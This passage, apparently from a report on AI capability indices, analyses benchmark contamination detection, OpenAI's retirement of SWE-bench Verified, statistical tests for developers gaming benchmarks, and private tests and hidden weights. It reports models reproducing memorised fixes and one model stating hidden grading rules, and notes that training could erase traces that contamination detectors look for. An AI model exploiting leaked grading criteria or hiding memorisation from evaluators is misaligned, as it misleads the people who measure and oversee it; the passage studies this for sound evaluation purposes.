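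Zarzecki and colleagues tested this method, LLM Dataset Inference, alongside two that do not need an unseen set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference makes its own comparison text by training a small model to continue passages from the benchmark. It then checks whether the audited model's token probabilities help a classifier tell real continuations from artificial ones. CoDeC measures a model's confidence in a text with and without another example from the same dataset placed before the text. The added example usually raises confidence if the dataset is unfamiliar, so CoDeC reports contamination if confidence falls on more than 80% of the texts. It reports no contamination if confidence falls on fewer than 60%, and anything in between is inconclusive.

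The study tested the methods on three tasks where the researchers knew what each model had trained on. The first used Pythia, a family of small research models, and samples of 2,000 documents from their published training collection. In the second, the methods had to identify which parts of GSM8K, MMLU and the reading comprehension benchmark DROP OLMo 2 had trained on. The third covered medical models and a family of Polish models.

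| Correct results | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: samples of pretraining text | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Task 2: benchmark splits | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Task 3: medical and Polish data | 65 of 94 | Not tested | 46 of 94 |

In total, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), but this figure makes them look better than they are. CoDeC got half of the first task right by reporting contamination every time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did well on the second task by almost always reporting no contamination, which was usually correct.

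No method could reliably tell whether a model had trained on a benchmark's test questions or on the questions meant for training. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three sizes of OLMo 2. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not used, probably because they differ slightly from the test questions in style or difficulty. CoDeC flagged the GSM8K training questions for one of the three models and the unused GSM8K test questions for two.

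Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did poorly because the benchmarks were small. A generator trained on 2,000 documents wrote continuations so unconvincing that a classifier could recognise them from the text alone. When Zarzecki and colleagues used continuations from a generator trained on far more data, the method got 23 of 32 results on Pythia correct, up from 12. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

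The researchers also applied two of the methods to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3 for GSM8K's training questions, so the researchers inferred that Google had probably not used them. The false alarms on OLMo 2 make the flags on Alibaba's and Meta's models hard to interpret. Gemma's result is also inconclusive, because in the third task the same method missed one medical benchmark's training questions in all seven models.

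### Probing internal activations

Training on a test question might leave traces in a model that hardly affect its token probabilities. Activation probing looks for these traces in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The evaluator runs suspect and unseen questions through the model, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The recording has to stop before the answer begins, because otherwise the classifier may pick up how well the model can solve a question instead of whether the question was in its training data.

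Braun tested a careful version of the probe on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had deliberately inserted questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into the model's training data. They had chosen the questions at random, so the rest of the same file was an ideal comparison set. Braun ran the probe four times, using one version of the model trained on the questions 7 times and another trained on them 50 times. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but it came from the version with fewer repetitions. The method also subtracts an estimate of the surface differences between the two sets, and that estimate was very uncertain. When Braun accounted for that uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

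The probe therefore failed to detect contamination that was certainly there. The correction was noisy enough to have hidden a real signal, so the experiment does not show that models lack one. But there is no good evidence yet that activation probing works on benchmark questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known search for traces of a benchmark led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in August 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It found faulty tests, which mostly make scores too low, and evidence that models had been exposed to the benchmark, which can make scores too high.

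OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 82 of them (59.4%). The share for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, since OpenAI had picked tasks that were difficult for o3. But those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, which would explain much of the slowdown.

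In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI separately searched for signs that models had been exposed to the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference fix, and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied those details itself.

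All three models could reproduce the fix or the wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence as a hint and produced the fix for a login problem, including a condition about passwords that the hint did not contain. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and the corrected line of code from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed.

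These examples prove that the models had seen the material, but not that they had seen it in a copy of the benchmark. The code that Claude quoted was in the public source code of Astropy, an astronomy package, before the fix. The number in the ID given to Gemini is the number of the original change on GitHub. Where a model saw the fix hardly matters for the score, because a model that has memorized the fix has the answer either way.

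Exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. Such recall added 6.2 points to the model's score if it explains all 31 solutions, but that is an extreme assumption because some may have been lucky guesses or sensible choices of name.

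On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It had a competitive reason to drop the benchmark, because the best score of 80.9% matched the one Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and the faulty tests alone were a good reason to retire a benchmark with scores this high. The evidence that models had seen individual tasks in training is convincing, but the evidence for the size of the effect is much weaker. OpenAI wrote that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score.

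The same search found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later stopped recommending that benchmark too, this time only because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which may be why the benchmark was missing from the launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

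### How much a positive or negative result proves

A reliable positive result, such as an exact completion of many long questions, proves that the model trained on the text or something very close to it. It does not show who put the text in the training data or whether anyone knew, since a web crawl and a deliberate copy leave the same trace. It also does not show how much training on the text raised the score.

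A negative result has more possible explanations. The model may have learned from reworded questions, or later training may have removed its ability to recite test questions. Anand notes that in the study by Wang and colleagues, a brief stage of reinforcement learning hid contamination from detectors. A developer could also hide the evidence on purpose. Braun warns that someone could erase the pattern an activation probe detects while leaving the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

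Closed models are even harder to check. Activation probing requires the weights, and the methods based on probabilities need an interface that returns the probability of every token in the evaluator's own text. Braun describes a statistically stronger test that needs the same kind of interface. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, but it detects only copies of the whole file. If the interface returns only written replies, an outsider can use only completion tests and canaries. Even those are awkward to use when the model reasons before it answers, and OpenAI left reasoning models out of its own search. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that a closed model's exposure to a benchmark should often be recorded as "unknown".

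The developer can search the training data itself, but this does not catch everything either. In the system card (model card) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes removing three kinds of documents:

- those with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark
- those that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one
- those with a canary string

Reworded AIME questions and their solutions still got past the filtering, much like the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. Anthropic noticed because Claude made a mistake in its working and arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, but wrote that it equalled 237, which is the correct answer to the problem.

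Anthropic later screened Claude's solutions as well as its training data. Unofficial notes titled *SWE-bench* describe the procedure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compares each solution with the reference fix and estimates the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's solution looks memorised, Anthropic drops that task from every model's score. Anthropic used the results to argue that contamination does not explain the new model's improvement. The screen can miss solutions that express a memorised idea in new code. Anthropic was also checking its own product with its own model. But outsiders could run the same check on a closed model, because it requires only the model's solutions and the published fixes.

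## Looking for gaming in an index's own data

An index maker holds scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. If a developer has inflated its scores on some benchmarks, those scores should look too high compared with its scores on the others. Anyone can check for this in published data, without access to the models or their training data.

### Epoch's test for benchmark gaming

Ho and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix to the paper behind the ECI. They split benchmarks into those developers had "optimized for" and those they had not, estimated models' capabilities separately from each group, and checked whether the first group gave higher estimates.

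They counted a benchmark as optimized-for if any of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had ever published a score on it. Such benchmarks tend to be older and easier, so they used only those created in 2024 or later. This left nine: Aider polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. They compared these with ten benchmarks that none of the eight had reported, chosen for having scores for the most models.

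Two separate fits produce two scales with different zero points and units. To make the scales comparable, the researchers put one benchmark in both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope at the same values in both fits. They repeated the comparison with each benchmark in this linking role. (The paper mentions 20 linking benchmarks and 40 fits, but nine plus ten benchmarks give 19 and 38.)

On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, which fits their estimate of 0.69 units a year for the period after April 2024. At their main estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. The gap is about three points on the published ECI scale.

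To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two equal groups, 100 times for each linking benchmark. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

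### What the test could have missed

A result that is not significant can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find it, and nineteen benchmarks is a small sample. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions or only one. The true gap would then have to equal six to eight months of progress for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The p-values are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same benchmarks.

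The test also cannot detect inflation that all models share. If every model scores too high on a benchmark by a similar amount, the fit gives the benchmark a lower difficulty estimate and leaves the capability estimates unchanged.

Averaging over all models can hide gaming by one developer. Suppose one of eight developers, with an eighth of the models, inflated its capability estimates on the benchmarks it optimized for by 0.4 units, or about nine months of progress. The average would rise by only 0.05 units. Part of that rise could also disappear, because the inflated scores make the benchmarks look easier, which lowers the estimates for other developers' models.

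Developers seem to differ widely in how much their models' scores depend on memorised test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and counted the other test questions that it reproduced word for word with their answers. They recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3. These losses overstate the benefit of memorisation, since a model might have solved some of the questions anyway. Still, the average loss of about six points would describe none of the four developers well.

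Ho and colleagues' definition of "optimized-for" is also very broad. A benchmark qualified if a company had published a single score on it, even though a company can publish a score without having trained for the benchmark. FrontierMath qualified even though most developers have never seen its questions. The unreported benchmarks include GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make software run faster. Training aimed at SWE-bench Verified would probably raise GSO-Bench scores too, which would narrow the measured gap between the two groups of benchmarks.

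The two groups also test different kinds of tasks. The unreported benchmarks include creative writing, playing the factory-building game Factorio and understanding physical scenes from images. A gap between the groups could reflect how good models are at such tasks rather than gaming, and real gaming could go unnoticed if models are unusually good at them. The random splits allow for these differences, but only by making the test less sensitive.

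The choice of data probably removed some gaming before the test began. Starting the data in 2024 excluded GSM8K and MMLU, which have much stronger evidence of inflated scores. Ho and colleagues had also avoided collecting results from models heavily optimized for a particular benchmark. The test is even weaker at detecting selective reporting. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) classifies the scores in Epoch's data by who produced them. For all nine optimized-for benchmarks, the main source is Epoch itself or an outside leaderboard, so developers had little chance to withhold bad results.

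### Residuals

A more detailed approach looks at individual scores. A residual is the gap between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score that its index value predicts:

residual = actual score − σ(α(C − D))

If a model with a predicted score of 72% actually scores 80%, its residual is +8 points.

Inflating one score also raises the model's index value, so the score's residual is smaller than the inflation. Suppose a model scores near 50% on four benchmarks with the same slope, and one of the scores is inflated by ten points. The model's estimated capability rises, which raises its predicted score on every benchmark by 2.5 points. The inflated score then has a residual of 7.5 points instead of ten, and the other three scores look 2.5 points too low.

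An inflated score raises the estimate of a model's capability, which shrinks the residual, the gap between the actual and predicted scores. This problem is worst on the benchmarks that a developer would gain most from gaming. If a model has four benchmark scores, and the inflated benchmark has the steep slope of ARC-AGI while the other three have the shallow slope of WeirdML, ten extra points leave a residual of only three. An analyst can avoid the problem by estimating the model's capability from its other benchmarks and predicting the score that was left out. This does not help if the developer has inflated all the scores by similar amounts.

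### Specialisation as a rival explanation

A positive residual shows that a score is unusually high for the model, but not why. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image benchmark GeoBench, and that Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Gemini models' high scores on GeoBench more plausibly come from better image understanding than from gaming. None of the eight developers had published a GeoBench score, so Google had little to gain from inflating its own. Claude's high score on SWE-bench Verified could likewise come from real strength in coding, though someone who saw only that result might suspect Anthropic of training on the benchmark's public tasks.

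Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives further evidence of specialisation. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. The main combination gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variation, so Epoch interprets it as general capability. The next one separates models good at agent tasks, such as office work and using a computer, from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

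The four benchmarks with large positive weights in this combination are The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and Factorio. Ho and colleagues list all of them except OSWorld as benchmarks that no major developer had reported scores on. Claude's advantage therefore appears even where a high score would have brought little publicity. The evidence is modest, because the combination was only borderline significant compared with random data, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores.

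Epoch AI also considers why one dimension explains so much of the variation in scores. All the benchmarks might depend on a single ability, or developers might be working on many separate abilities at once. If the abilities are largely separate, honest developers with different priorities will produce uneven scores, so residuals are weaker evidence of gaming.

Claude's strength in coding has also lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI with Epoch's separate indices for the two fields. Most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering and lower on mathematics than their general ECI would suggest, although the mathematics gap was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A leak of SWE-bench Verified alone would not easily explain an advantage across several coding benchmarks over several generations.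 Training on the kinds of tasks that coding benchmarks use could explain it, but so could a broader improvement in programming, and residuals cannot separate the two.

One response is to estimate several skills for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four and predicts left-out scores much better than a version with one, which suggests that many residuals in a one-number index reflect differences in skills. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the statistical model needed extra assumptions before separate runs produced the same four skills. Extra skills can also hide gaming, because if several developers train for the same group of benchmarks, the inflated scores may show up as a skill.

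### How large ordinary residuals are

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, predicted the GPQA Diamond scores of 34 models from their scores on SWE-bench Verified. The typical error was 8.2 points. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points above the prediction and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below. Amin describes this as a difference in emphasis, not as evidence of what caused it. GPT-5.4's residual (its actual score minus its predicted score) changed by 7.8 points when the same model used more computation to reason. An eight-point residual for one model is therefore weak evidence of anything its developer did in training.

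The predictions should improve with more benchmarks, but they remain imprecise. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. On 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was less than 15% of the actual score. For a model that scores 60%, the typical error could therefore be almost nine points.

### A stronger test

The timing of a residual could help separate gaming from specialisation. A developer that is good at coding should do well on coding benchmarks both before and after they become important. Gaming should raise its residual on a particular benchmark once the questions are public or an index has adopted the benchmark. A test could work as follows:

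1. Choose benchmarks with high leverage, and record when their questions became public and when an index adopted them.
2. Estimate each model's capability from its other benchmarks, preferably ones with private questions.
3. Calculate how much one developer's average residual changed after the date in question.
4. Subtract the change for other developers' models over the same period.
5. Repeat the calculation on a similar benchmark whose questions stayed private or that no index adopted.

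Steps 3 and 4 give

effect = (r_after − r_before) for the developer − (r_after − r_before) for the others

where r is the average residual. If the developer's models really became better at coding, step 5 should show a similar rise on the comparison benchmark. Step 5 also helps when every developer games the benchmark, because step 4 would then remove most of the effect.

Contamination is easier to detect using the date a benchmark was published, and a response to incentives using the date an index adopted it. Adoption by the Intelligence Index is more useful for this than adoption by the ECI, because it gives a benchmark a known weight on a known day. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are already widely used, so developers may have had reasons to train for them long before they entered the ECI.

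This test would need a lot of data. Suppose residuals have a standard deviation of eight points across models, a developer has four models before the date and four after, and its competitors have 20 of each. The estimated effect would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the true effect would have to be about 17 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging over five benchmarks would lower the required effect to about 8 points if their residuals were independent.

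### Attempts in 2026

Zhu came closest to running such a test, in a study of how fast AI prices fall for a given level of capability. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models, using mainly Epoch's data. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones. Zhu checked whether models of equal estimated capability scored differently on these benchmarks depending on when they were released.

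Zhu preregistered the main comparison, which was between models released before and after each benchmark was published. Only three of the ten linking benchmarks had enough models in both groups. Among the other benchmarks in the data, SWE-bench Verified had no scores from models older than the benchmark, and FrontierMath had only seven. Evaluators could fix this for future benchmarks by running a range of older models on each one when it comes out.

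All three benchmarks that Zhu could test (WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons) showed a difference after a correction for scores near the ceiling. But WeirdML and OTIS Mock AIME showed no significant constant shift between older and newer models. A constant shift is the simplest pattern that contamination would produce.

A second comparison grouped models by year of release and found differences on six of nine benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and GPQA Diamond. Zhu considers this consistent with contamination but notes that models from different years differ in other ways too. Selective reporting or changes in test settings could also have contributed, since the scores for all of the six except GPQA Diamond come mainly from developers' own reports, while those for the other three do not.

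When Zhu removed the six benchmarks and refitted the scale, the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998). But under one method of handling measurement error, the estimated fall in prices slowed from 53% a year to 30%. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was not statistically significant. Removing six of ten linking benchmarks might also alter the scale even if none were contaminated. Still, the result shows that the distances between models can change while their ranking stays nearly the same, and an index's estimate of the pace of progress depends on those distances.

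Zhu also divided the models into two groups by developer and found differences on three of the ten benchmarks. Only the difference on OTIS Mock AIME (p = 0.002) remains significant after correcting for ten statistical tests. Selective reporting cannot explain it, because Epoch itself ran all the evaluations on that benchmark, but specialisation in mathematics could. Zhu did not look at models before and after publication in this comparison.

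*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares what two successive models from one developer write, rather than their residuals, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is part of the Intelligence Index. On nine of 63 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent grading rules that were missing from its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. In a separate probe, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. It gave the exact vocal ranges that the grading program checks, although the task did not mention them. A model could know typical vocal ranges from music textbooks, but such general knowledge does not easily explain the increase from one model to the next. The comparison does not show how much K3.1 Pro's score rose as a result. The change in residual between the two models would give a rough estimate if both had enough scores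 on other benchmarks.

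## Private questions, hidden weights and rules for missing scores

Gaming is hard to prove from an index's own data, so index makers have good reason to make gaming harder in advance. They can hide questions or weights, replace questions regularly, and set rules for which results count. Most of these measures have a drawback, often that outsiders can check less of the index.

### Private test sets at Artificial Analysis

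In less than two months, Artificial Analysis tripled the share of its Intelligence Index that depends on private questions or hidden answers, to make gaming harder.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Main change to private tests | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | None | 20% |
| 4.2 | September | Added AA-Briefcase at 15% | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | Added AutomationBench-AA at 5% | 45% |
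| 5.0 | October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 at 15% | 60% |

If a model gains ten points on every public benchmark by memorising answers, its index value rises by 8 points under version 4.1 but by only 4 under version 5. Artificial Analysis also stopped counting questions that it had published itself. The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and the current version leaves out the 600 that were released as a public sample.

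IT之家 interprets the first version 5 results as a sign that the change removed inflated scores. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

The individual scores only partly support this reading. The gaps were most striking on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%. Anyone can download the questions of both benchmarks, so privacy cannot explain those gaps. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, about the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, best fits the gaming explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model there (67%), and its output on that benchmark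 included grading rules missing from its instructions.

Version 5 replaced so many tests at once that nobody can separate the effect of private questions from that of harder tasks. Artificial Analysis could separate them by also scoring every model on its public example tasks and publishing the two results side by side.

### Private content with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answers, the grading rule, and the method of combining results into one score. The design is the explanation of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They want benchmark makers to keep the content secret and publish the design.

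One of their examples is the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. For a progress index, the equivalent of those studies would be evidence that AI models with higher index values do better at real work. Another example is the face recognition test run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST publishes its protocols and detailed results but keeps its photographs secret, often even after an evaluation has ended. It also has no competing product of its own.

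These cases show that the public can trust a benchmark whose questions are secret. They are weaker evidence about whether secrecy reduces gaming, because Truong and colleagues did not compare similar benchmarks with and without secret content. Developers can also learn from a public design what kind of task to practise, so they can still train on the test task.

### Hidden weights

Truong and colleagues count the method of combining scores as content, so their proposal would also hide an index's weights. Artificial Analysis and Epoch currently publish theirs, as a table and as code. The case for secrecy comes from a 2018 model by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer. In the model, an employer rewards a worker based on two measures of performance and announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights.

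For example, a developer might have ten weeks to prepare a model for an index with two benchmarks, A and B. Each week of work adds two points on A or one point on B, and only the developer knows this. If the index maker publishes equal weights, the developer spends all ten weeks on A, and the index rises by 10 points although B has not improved.

Now suppose the index maker says it will toss a coin to decide which benchmark gets 80% of the weight and which gets 20%.

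| Weeks on A and B | Gain on A | Gain on B | Index gain if A has 80% | Index gain if B has 80% | Average index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 3⅓ and 6⅔ | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

A developer that cares only about its average gain still puts all its time into A. A very cautious developer divides its time so that both scores rise equally, and gains 6.7 index points whichever way the coin falls. Secrecy therefore changes behaviour only if developers dislike risk.

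Hiding the weights also helps only if the developer knows something that the index maker does not. An index maker that knew A was twice as easy to raise as B could publish weights of one-third for A and two-thirds for B, so that a week of work on either benchmark would add the same amount to the index. Truong and colleagues report that Ederer, Holden and Meyer's result depends on both conditions.

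AI developers know more than index makers about which scores they can raise easily. Whether they dislike risk is much less clear, because so much of the reward goes to whoever is first. If the developer in the example needs 12 more points to take the lead, it has no chance of gaining them by dividing its time, but a 50% chance if it spends all its time on A.

Weights are also hard to keep secret. If an index maker publishes the index values and benchmark scores of nine models, anyone can usually solve for nine fixed weights, though rounding makes the answer less exact. To prevent this, the maker would have to hide the benchmark scores too, or regularly draw new weights, which could change the models' ranking for reasons unrelated to their quality.

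The Intelligence Index already contains one small set of hidden weights, because Artificial Analysis does not reveal which 40 CritPt problems it uses. But it does say that it chose them by dropping the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A developer with a similar model can therefore guess many of the 30 by noting which problems its own model always solves.

### Random questions, and when secrecy backfires

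Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg reached a related conclusion in 2020 by modelling people who put effort into looking better to an automated decision system. They measured the system by its accuracy minus that effort, and proved that the best result requires some randomness in the decisions. Truong and colleagues apply this idea through a hidden test that changes, so a developer who submits the same model twice can get different scores.

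Suppose a developer has worked out the answers to 100 private questions that its model would otherwise fail. If all 100 are in a fixed test of 500 questions, the model's score rises by 20 points. If the evaluator instead draws 500 questions from a pool of 5,000 for each test, the average gain is 2 points. A fixed test of all 5,000 would also limit the gain to 2 points, but it would cost ten times as much to run.

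Giving each model its own random draw of questions makes comparisons between models noisier. If two equally good models each solve half the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points when they get different sets of 500 questions, and 2.2 points when they get the same 500 and their results have a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator can recover some of this precision by giving the same draw to every model released in the same month.

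Neither result shows that secrecy helps in general. Braverman and Garg consider it impractical to keep a decision rule secret, since some information leaks over time. Truong and colleagues also cite two studies in which hiding a fixed rule did harm. In one, by Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy made decisions less accurate when the designer did not know what participants believed about the hidden rule. A secret test of office work could become less accurate in the same way if developers wrongly believed that it rewarded long reports and trained their models to write them.

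In the other study, Bechavod and colleagues looked at groups whose members pool what they learn about a hidden rule. Groups that learn more have an advantage. Similarly, a large company that submits many models to a private benchmark could learn more about it than a newcomer that submits only one.

Secrecy also does harm when it discourages useful effort. Artificial Analysis assigns 5% of its index to avoiding false answers, and publishing that weight gives developers a reason to build models that answer "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer.

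An index maker can also announce a change before deciding the details, so that there are no details to leak. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1998 that leaving parts of a contract open can be best when some aspects of performance cannot be verified. Artificial Analysis did something similar in September, when it announced that the private share would rise again in version 5 but did not name the tests it would add.

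### Private questions on developers' computers

Truong and colleagues point out that a student who takes the SAT remembers a few questions, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers can log every question an evaluator sends. A private set may therefore be fully private only the first time a developer's model is tested on it. To deal with this, Scale AI excludes models from SEAL, its family of private leaderboards, if their developers may already have seen the questions. This protects the ranking, but a company that launches models often soon needs a new set of questions for each launch.

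Without the answers, logged questions are less useful for training, although a company could pay experts to solve them.

Grading can also expose private questions, along with their answers. In AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with the correct answer. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check submissions against private criteria, and the same message includes the task's instructions. In FrontierCode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges changes to software. These three benchmarks make up 45% of the index, or three-quarters of its private share.

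Contracts may bar these companies from keeping the data, and there is no public evidence that any of them has misused it. But developers whose models do not serve as judges, such as Moonshot, have no comparable access to the answers. An index maker could avoid sending the answers to any developer by running an open-weight judge on its own computers. Some tasks need no AI judge. AutomationBench-AA, for example, uses ordinary programs to check what the agent changed in the simulated office software.

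### Conflicts of interest and hidden errors

When outsiders cannot inspect the questions, they have to trust whoever wrote them. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Truong and colleagues warn that Scale AI's clients could have an advantage if the data they buy resembles the private tests, even if the data contains no test questions. FrontierCode raises a similar concern because its maker, Cognition, sells AI coding tools.

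The best-known dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. They argue that the secrecy and a merely verbal promise not to train on the problems invalidate the very idea of AI evaluation.

That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The secrecy was still a serious failure. Readers of the o3 announcement didn't know that OpenAI had access its competitors lacked, so they had no reason to treat its score differently from a score on any other private test. Epoch holds back 50 questions from OpenAI, but so few questions can reveal only a very large advantage. A stronger rule would allow a developer to fund a benchmark but not to receive any questions beyond the public sample.

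Hidden errors can also force an index maker to correct old scores. For the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, with their error rate of 43%, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100%, which means dividing by 0.57. A raw score of 40% then counts as 70%. The correction also magnifies gaming, because ten extra raw points count as 17.5. (If the errors are wrong answers, a raw score above 57% would suggest that the model had seen them, since it would have to reproduce some of them.)

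Errors can go unnoticed for some time even when a test's questions are public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used benchmarks, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K. The review must have used a broad definition of invalid, because leading models agree with more than 90% of GSM8K's published answers. But outsiders could carry out the review only because the questions were public. An index maker could allow the same check on a private test by publishing the questions after the test is retired, when leaks no longer matter.

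### New and generated questions

A question written after a model finished training cannot have been in its training data. In 2023, the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, the programming competition site. Truong and colleagues report that it solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally difficult for GPT-4, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

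LiveCodeBench applies this idea routinely by collecting new problems from three programming competition sites. Its problems are free of contamination only if they are newer than the model being tested, though Artificial Analysis calls the benchmark contamination-free. A problem that is new today may be in the training data of models released next month. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 and now lists it among its older tests.

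A progress index is meant to compare models over time, and regularly replacing its questions makes that harder. When the new questions are harder, every new model looks worse. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 44 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and 32 on version 5 a month later, although it had not become less capable. For this reason, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka stresses the date of any snapshot of the index.

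An evaluator can retest older models on the new questions, as long as those models are still available from their developers. It can also keep some old questions in each new set and use them to put both sets on the same scale. But those are the questions that models are most likely to have memorised. If new models do well on them for that reason, the fit overestimates both the difficulty of the rest of the new set and the models' capability.

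Generating questions by computer is cheaper than writing them by hand. A program can change the numbers and names in a template each time it tests a model and calculate the new answer. This works well against memorised wording, since the small models that had memorised MATH solutions failed almost completely once the numbers changed. But it does little to stop training on similar tasks, because a developer that recognises the template can write its own generator and produce unlimited practice material. The evaluator therefore has to keep the templates secret and replace them too.

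### How to count a missing score

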